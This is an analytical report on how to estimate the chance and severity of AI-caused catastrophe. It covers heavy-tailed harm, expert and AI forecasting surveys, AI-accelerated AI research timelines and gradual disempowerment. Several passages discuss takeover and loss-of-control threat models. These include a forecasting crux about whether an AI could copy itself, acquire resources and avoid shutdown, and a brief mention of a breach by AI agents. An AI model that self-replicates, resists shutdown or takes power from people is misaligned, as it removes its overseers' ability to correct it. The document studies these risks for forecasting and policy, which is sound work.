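Weitzman's point about learning from few observations applies more strongly to AI than to the climate, because AI has a shorter record and changes faster. AI also has no equivalent of Nordhaus's ice cores, since nobody has a physical record of how much damage highly capable AI can do. Weitzman allows one exception, when strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. The hospital agent's prepaid card provides such a limit, but only on financial losses.

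The two also disagreed about whether people could correct course once they saw a disaster coming. Weitzman doubted they could, because about 35 per cent of the carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there after a century. Waiting to learn more may be reasonable for a faulty chatbot, which operators can withdraw within hours, but it would not be for a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

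Nordhaus's point about policy also applies to AI. If one safeguard halves the chance of AI disasters of every size and another of equal cost cuts it by a quarter, the first is better whatever the tail looks like. The tail matters when a government decides how much to spend on the first safeguard, or whether to delay a technology. Delay can also have a heavy tail, for example if the delayed AI would have helped to stop a pandemic. Weitzman raises the same difficulty about remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and does not claim to resolve it.

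### Whether population is the right ceiling

A ceiling of 8.2 billion counts only the deaths of people alive today. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

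The philosopher Jan Narveson had argued in 1973 that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but people who are never born lose nothing, since they never exist. The number of people alive is then roughly the right ceiling on the harm. Parfit's main difficulty for such views is that today's choices affect who will be born. If a policy of using up the world's resources changes who is born in 200 years, and those people's lives are still worth living, it has made none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet most people think the policy is wrong.

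Anyone who counts future people also has to estimate how many would have lived. If the population stays at 8.2 billion and people live for 80 years, about 100 million are born each year. Another 10,000 years would bring a trillion people, and another million years 100 trillion. Many economists discount the future, and at a rate of 1 per cent a year, all future births count for only about 10 billion people.

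This choice can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation. In the example with an exponent of 0.5, suppose the analyst treats any loss above the population as extinction instead of ruling it out. About one event in 12,800 then kills everyone, and the average is 1.3 million deaths. Including 10 billion future people in the losses from extinction raises the average to about 2.1 million, and including 100 trillion raises it to about 8 billion.

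Martin Hellman's *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* calls the harm from human extinction "infinite from our perspective" and puts the chance of extinction by an asteroid at about one in a million per century. If the harm is literally infinite, that risk has the same expected harm as a one-in-two chance of extinction, so we can't use expected harm to decide which to reduce first.

A death toll leaves out permanent disempowerment if everyone survives. Philosophers who think only the quality of people's lives matters could consider it a small loss, provided the AI systems in charge treated people well. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom implies the opposite. He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Neither view gives a rate for converting disempowerment into deaths. If an analyst decides that disempowerment is as bad as the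 death of a tenth of humanity, a 1 per cent chance of it adds the equivalent of 8.2 million deaths to the expected loss. If the analyst decides it is as bad as losing 100 trillion future people, the same chance adds the equivalent of a trillion.

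## What forecasters say at different levels of severity

AI has not caused disasters large enough to show how quickly the probability of harm falls as its severity increases, so researchers have asked for forecasts instead. Between 2022 and 2026, they ran four large forecasting exercises with experts, superforecasters and AI systems. The questions covered events ranging from 50 deaths to human extinction.

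### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of them on AI. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and the organisers gave prizes for well-argued reasons. For the two main questions about AI, participants estimated the chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

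According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The medians for the death of a tenth of humanity were 12 per cent and 2.13 per cent. If we treat each pair of medians as one person's view, the experts thought about a quarter of such catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters thought just under a fifth would. Participants who doubted extinction argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

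Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. Among both experts and superforecasters, those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, but that group contained only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so a high score may reflect familiarity with their views rather than knowledge of AI.

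### Three later exercises

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Delphi study of 272 experts. The experts came from 37 countries and had either worked on AI risk or governance for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

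The experts considered what each of 24 risks might lead to by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions against it. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe. The highest probabilities were for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0 per cent. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, both fell to about 12 per cent, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

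The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) roughly once a month. It had recruited 339 specialists in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy when it launched the panel in November 2025. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, it asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

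The experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. They put the chance by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The panel's early answers about rapid progress are not suitable weights for these two figures. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the early question asked members to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, which is not the probability of rapid progress.

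The AIRO dashboard reports AI systems' forecasts on similar questions. In September 2026 it used the median of the answers from GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47 per cent by 2030 and 6 per cent by 2050. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 per cent (Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra).

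| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
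| AIRO models, 2026 | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 (average) | "Catastrophic" harm from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Not asked | Not asked |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | Not given | 62% | Not asked |

### Why 21.5 per cent and 0.3 per cent are compatible

The Delphi experts' highest figure for 2030 is about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3 per cent. The two figures are compatible, because any event that killed a tenth of humanity would also be catastrophic by the Delphi study's definition. Someone could accept both figures if they believed that roughly one catastrophe in 70 would be that large.

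The death tolls that define a catastrophe are far apart, at 1 million for the Delphi study and about 820 million for LEAP. The Delphi study also counts harms that kill nobody. False information, for example, received a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and could reach the top level through what MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* calls a "global breakdown of truth and trust". Even with precautions, environmental harm stayed at 12 per cent and inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent, and neither suggests a million sudden deaths. Financial damage alone can also qualify as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

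The 24 Delphi risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added. An AI system that helped to design a biological weapon, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. But if all the risks were the same few disasters under different names, the combined chance could be little more than the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated.

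Another difference is that the Delphi figures are means, whereas LEAP reports medians. If nine people say 1 per cent and one says 80 per cent, the median is 1 per cent but the mean is 8.9 per cent. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. If the Delphi answers were skewed to the same degree, a mean of 21.5 per cent would correspond to a median of about 7 per cent.

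Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. The Delphi participants specialised in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may worry more than other experts, especially about their own subject. Recruitment might also help explain the gap between the two panels in the table that answered the same question about a tenth of humanity. The AI experts of 2022 gave 12 per cent by 2100, while the LEAP experts, answering after four more years of rapid progress in AI, gave 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an even more self-selected group, people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, they gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a slightly reworded version of the question that the 1,321 researchers had answered.

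### The tail implied by the expert panel

LEAP's two figures for 2050 can be turned into a rough estimate of how quickly the experts think AI disasters become rarer as they grow. If events arrive at random and the chance of at least one is $p$, the expected number of events $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda = -\ln(1-p)$$

For $p$ = 62 per cent, this gives 0.97 events by the end of 2050, or roughly one every 25 years. For $p$ = 2 per cent, it gives 0.020 events, or roughly one every 1,200 years. Events that meet the lower threshold are therefore about 48 times as common as those that kill a tenth of humanity, although the death toll at the higher threshold is 16.4 million times as large. If a power law connects the two points, its exponent is

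$$a = \frac{\ln 48}{\ln 16{,}400{,}000} \approx 0.23$$

This is a very heavy tail. Disasters ten times as deadly would be only 1.7 times rarer, compared with about four times rarer under the exponents Cirillo and Taleb found for wars and epidemics. Almost all the expected harm comes from the largest events. A 2 per cent chance of at least 820 million deaths adds at least 16.4 million to the expected toll, while a 62 per cent chance of exactly 50 deaths adds 31.

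The exponent depends on some doubtful assumptions. An event can meet LEAP's lower threshold through damage alone, so some of the 0.97 events might kill nobody. If half of them killed fewer than 50 people, the exponent would fall to 0.19 and the tail would be even heavier.

Events may also come in clusters, which would raise the exponent instead. Suppose the experts' 62 per cent is the chance of about 20 such events by 2050, with a 38 per cent chance of none. The expected number is then about 12, and the exponent rises to 0.39. An exponent of 0.62, the figure found for epidemics, would require about 600 events by 2050, or two a month.

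Nor do two medians necessarily describe anyone's opinion. Suppose three forecasters answer as follows:

| Forecaster | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | A tenth of humanity dies | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.47 |
| B | 62% | 10% | 0.13 |
| C | 30% | 2% | 0.17 |

The medians are 62 per cent and 2 per cent, as in LEAP, but none of the three gave that pair of answers or has an implied exponent of 0.23. A better method would be to calculate an exponent for each panellist and report how much the exponents vary.

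A single curve may also not fit both thresholds. The infrastructure errors and cyberattacks that LEAP's forecasters mostly expected may be limited in how much harm they can do, and the forecasters may have had a different kind of disaster in mind for the threshold of a tenth of humanity. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything that large could happen. In that case, disasters between the two thresholds could be very unlikely.

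Other forecasts suggest that it is not. The curve implies a 15 per cent chance by 2050 of an AI disaster that kills at least 100,000 people. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts on biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median rose from 0.3 per cent to 1.5 per cent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If AI had those abilities from now on and the higher rate lasted until 2050, the increase alone would add up to about a 25 per cent chance of such an epidemic. That is more than the 15 per cent the curve implies for AI disasters of every kind, though the figures come from different people and the epidemic estimate is conditional.

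If the curve's exponent also applied in 2030, the different death tolls would explain only part of the gap between LEAP and the Delphi study. Lowering the threshold from 820 million deaths to 1 million would raise LEAP's 0.3 per cent only to about 1.4 per cent. The remaining 15-fold difference would have to come from the non-fatal harms, the use of means and the choice of experts, or from a real difference of opinion.

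### The spread of individual estimates

A median shows little of the disagreement within a group. The middle 90 per cent of the 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave answers from 0 to 70 per cent. The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, the 1,489 people who answered the question about extinction or lasting disempowerment gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent. Only about a tenth of those contacted took part. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles, apparently from the same survey. A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more.

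Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy. Different definitions of "doom" can hardly explain a nearly 10,000-fold difference.

People who work on safety inside AI companies do not agree either. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade says that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews cannot show what typical employees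 think.

Pooling opinions removes only part of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) analysed LEAP's early questions, which were mainly about AI progress. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if all the panellists agreed on a best guess, their forecasts would still cover a wide range of outcomes.

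### Why experts do not persuade each other

The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for persuading each other, but experts and superforecasters remained far apart on AI. Critics suggested that some participants had never properly considered the arguments. To test this, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried participants were AI specialists recommended by the project's funder and the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

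The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate moved only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

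The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, leaving about 95 per cent of the disagreement unresolved.

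Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 per cent and the worried group at 88 per cent. Agreement that powerful AI is coming is not enough to close the gap in estimates of extinction risk. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters then raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, still only a sixth of the experts' estimate, which rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

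According to Rosenberg and colleagues, one key source of the groups' disagreement was how long AI will take to far surpass humans in all relevant fields. The median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But the worried group and the sceptics gave similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent respectively, of at least one very bad outcome over the next 1,000 years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. Much of the disagreement about severity by 2100 is therefore about when severe harm would arrive.

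The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues often found broader assumptions behind these differences. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived. No forecasting question for the next few years can settle which starting point is better. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would make them more concerned. The Hugging Face breach is evidence of that sort, although the agents were not trying to seize power.

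Forecasters can disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe and still favour the same policy. Several sceptics thought a 1 per cent risk was far too high to accept. One said that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance.

### AI systems as risk forecasters

AI systems can answer hundreds of questions without tiring and update their answers whenever the news changes. They have also become accurate. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasters on questions about economic data, sport, the weather and politics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the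 superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also notes that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that almost exactly matched the market prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any entrant had improved on those prices. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse and none had clearly done better. The superforecasters' median had not beaten the market price either, so the result does not count against AI in particular. It does suggest that ForecastBench partly measures the ability to use a good market price, and no market has a record of pricing AI catastrophes correctly.

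Even full parity with superforecasters would provide limited support for AIRO's estimates, because superforecasters have little track record on technical questions or events decades away. Equal scores on ordinary questions have also not led to similar answers about catastrophe. AIRO's estimate of 6 per cent by 2050 is eight times the figure superforecasters gave in 2022, though some of the difference may reflect developments in AI since then.

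No question about an AI catastrophe on this scale has ever resolved "yes", and we would learn very little from a series of "no" answers. AIRO gave a 0.01 per cent chance of such a catastrophe within 12 months. If none occurs in that time, its forecast will get almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 1 per cent.

Agreement between AI systems is also weak evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 researcher survey. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70 per cent. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect what people have written and choices made in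 training, so they should not be counted as independent estimates.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 per cent at the low end of the price range to 13.2 per cent at the high end. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, but they may also have absorbed more of the published estimates or been trained differently. Kauk suggests training models without those estimates to see whether their answers change. If the answers stayed near 10 per cent, simple copying would be a less likely explanation, but the test could not show that 10 per cent was correct.

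## Whether the timing can be specified

All of these forecasts have an end date, such as 2030 or 2050, but the date alone doesn't show how much warning people would get. That depends on when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe and how fast the harm spreads. A regulator also needs to know how long today's risk assessment will stay accurate, because a limit based on this year's models may not apply to next year's.

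### When dangerous capabilities could arrive

In late 2026, much of the debate about timing concerned how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company had made as much progress in one year as would have taken about two at the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

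Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated a doubling overall but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the speed-up look larger than it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

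Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

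They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. A twofold total speed-up gives this figure if AI accounts for 80 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, since $2^{0.8}$ is about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold at the ends of METR's range. The lower figure would have surprised few people. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

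Lifland and colleagues projected the trend in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending staff members' estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated gives late 2027. The dates roughly agree, but several of the methods use data from the same company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

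The date depends heavily on whether AI's acceleration of AI research is self-reinforcing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that research requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to contribute more and more just to sustain the faster pace.

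Suppose a dangerous capability is eight years away at the old rate of progress, and researchers now make the first year's worth of that progress in six months.

| How long each further year's worth of progress takes | Time until the capability arrives |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 12 months |
| 10 per cent less time than the one before | 34 months |
| The same time | 48 months |
| 10 per cent more time than the one before | 69 months |

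Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this.

Other forecasters give later dates. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. In spring 2026, before METR's findings, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

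None of these is a date for a catastrophe, and the AI Futures Project's dates also depend on how fast companies choose to develop AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If companies did so, a forecast of 2027 could be wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

The public may also learn of a dangerous capability only after it exists. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration of AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning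 threshold.

### The record of past forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

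| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
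| Todd | AI scores 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project | The largest AI company has $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters | No large effect on GDP or employment yet | None so far |

The first error is about 28 years, while the errors on revenue and task length are less than a year. The errors are not independent. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. One wrong guess about the trend could produce several of the misses in the table.

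In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast that human-level AI would arrive in the 2050s, based on estimates of how much computing power it would need and how quickly developers would obtain that power. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that this date was about 20 years too late, even though most of the assumptions that critics attacked turned out to be right.

The AI Futures Project's record shows the danger of simply making all forecast dates earlier. Its April 2025 scenario had AI automating its own development in 2027. By the end of that year the group thought this too early and expected superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one member's date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo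 and Halstead (2026) made their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident". The jump to 2027 came less than three months later. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that the group now inferred from METR's report.

### What yearly rates assume

A forecast for several dates also contains an assumption about when the danger will be greatest. If the chance of a catastrophe is $p_1$ by year $t_1$ and $p_2$ by year $t_2$, the average yearly rate between them is

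$$r = \frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\,\ln\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)$$

The table applies this to the forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The first period runs from the date of each survey to the end of 2030, about 4.5 years for the expert panel and about 4.3 for AIRO. The last two rows use the experts' answers when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to assume slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

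| Forecast | Chance by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | Yearly rate 2031–2050 | Yearly rate 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| AIRO | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The experts' main forecast is a nearly constant risk of roughly one chance in 1,200 to 1,600 each year. That is odd because most of them expect AI to become far more capable. A constant rate would be more natural for asteroids, which don't become more dangerous from one decade to the next. The risk from AI could stay constant if defences improved as fast as the danger grew, but that would be a coincidence.

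The conditional forecasts suggest that uncertainty about the pace of AI progress better explains the fairly flat line. With rapid progress, the experts' rate is highest before 2050 and then halves, whereas with slow progress it peaks between 2031 and 2050. A group that is unsure which pace to expect can produce a fairly flat line even if few of its members expect a constant danger.

AIRO's rate is almost three times as high from 2031 to 2050 as before, and it halves after 2050. The AI systems behind it appear to forecast that the most dangerous period will begin in a few years and eventually pass. The rate also rises before 2031, since their estimate of 0.01 per cent for the first 12 months implies a rate about 14 times higher over the rest of the period to 2030. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, a first-year risk this low would make sense only if such a system were fairly safe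 or took time to do damage.

The estimated rate of catastrophe can fall without the world becoming safer. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, causing a catastrophe at a rate of 2 per cent a year, or safe, never causing one. The average rate starts at 1 per cent a year. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the chance that AI is dangerous has fallen to 27 per cent, so the average rate is only about 0.5 per cent, even though AI itself has not changed.

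The panel's 62 per cent chance of a smaller disaster by 2050 (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) is also spread fairly evenly over time. If such a disaster happens, the experts see a 25 per cent chance that it will come by the end of 2031 and a 50 per cent chance that it will come by 2035. If these estimates assume that the disaster happens by 2050, the annual risk is about 3 per cent until 2031, 5 per cent until 2035 and 4 per cent after that.

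### Sudden and gradual harm

These calculations treat a catastrophe as an event with a date. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks because the second could unfold without any such event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A "decisive" risk is an abrupt catastrophe, usually caused by a superintelligent system. An "accumulative" risk builds up, possibly over decades, through many smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption. These harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse, which may be quick.

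Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the most detailed version of the slow process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025):

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes cheaper or better in these roles, and competition pushes organisations to use it even if their leaders would prefer not to.
3. The organisations then have less reason to serve people, who can no longer put pressure on them by refusing to work or pay.
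4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, a company that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that favour it.

This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seeking power, so the argument doesn't depend on the disputed evidence about AI systems' goals. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent for the third step, since some of them need little tax revenue from their citizens and give those citizens little say in government.

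The first step is open to doubt. Many governments spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, and on people who will never be able to work. But retired people can vote and have working relatives, so this spending doesn't show how a government would treat a whole population it didn't need.

Critics can also object that voters would notice and stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals, and that voting becomes a weaker check as the state depends less on its citizens. People might also own the AI systems and live on the profits, as pensioners live on investments. This would help those who owned enough, as long as courts and police protected their property.

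The argument is also hard to disprove with observations from a single year. Suppose the share of national income that goes to workers falls by 3 per cent each year, starting from 60 per cent. It drops to 58.2 per cent in the first year, which could be due to a recession, and to 28 per cent after 25 years. By then an observer could be confident that something had happened, but not about when it began.

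Rules about single incidents, such as California's, would never apply to a slow disaster. The expert panel's definition of a catastrophe could also miss it, because the definition counts only deaths within five years. If 2 per cent of the people alive died each year, 9.6 per cent would die in five years, which is below the panel's threshold of 10 per cent. About 0.8 per cent of the world's population already dies each year, so AI could cause roughly 100 million extra deaths a year for decades without meeting the definition.

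Insurers have already faced a version of this problem with asbestos. Workers breathed in the fibres for years and fell ill decades later, and US courts had to decide whether the claim fell under the policy in force at exposure, the one in force at diagnosis, or the policies for every year between. Doctors can diagnose an asbestos disease, but with a gradual loss of influence, the parties would first have to agree that a loss had occurred.

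### Slow adoption as a limit on speed

Gradual disempowerment requires organisations to adopt AI widely, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that this will take decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products, getting people to use them and reorganising businesses around them. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In fields where mistakes can kill, such as medicine, safety requirements slow adoption further. An AI system can do less damage if it isn't in charge of anything important, and slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes.

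The economic record so far supports them. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 per cent most forecasters expected but still a small share. Those who predicted fast technical progress were right, but Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

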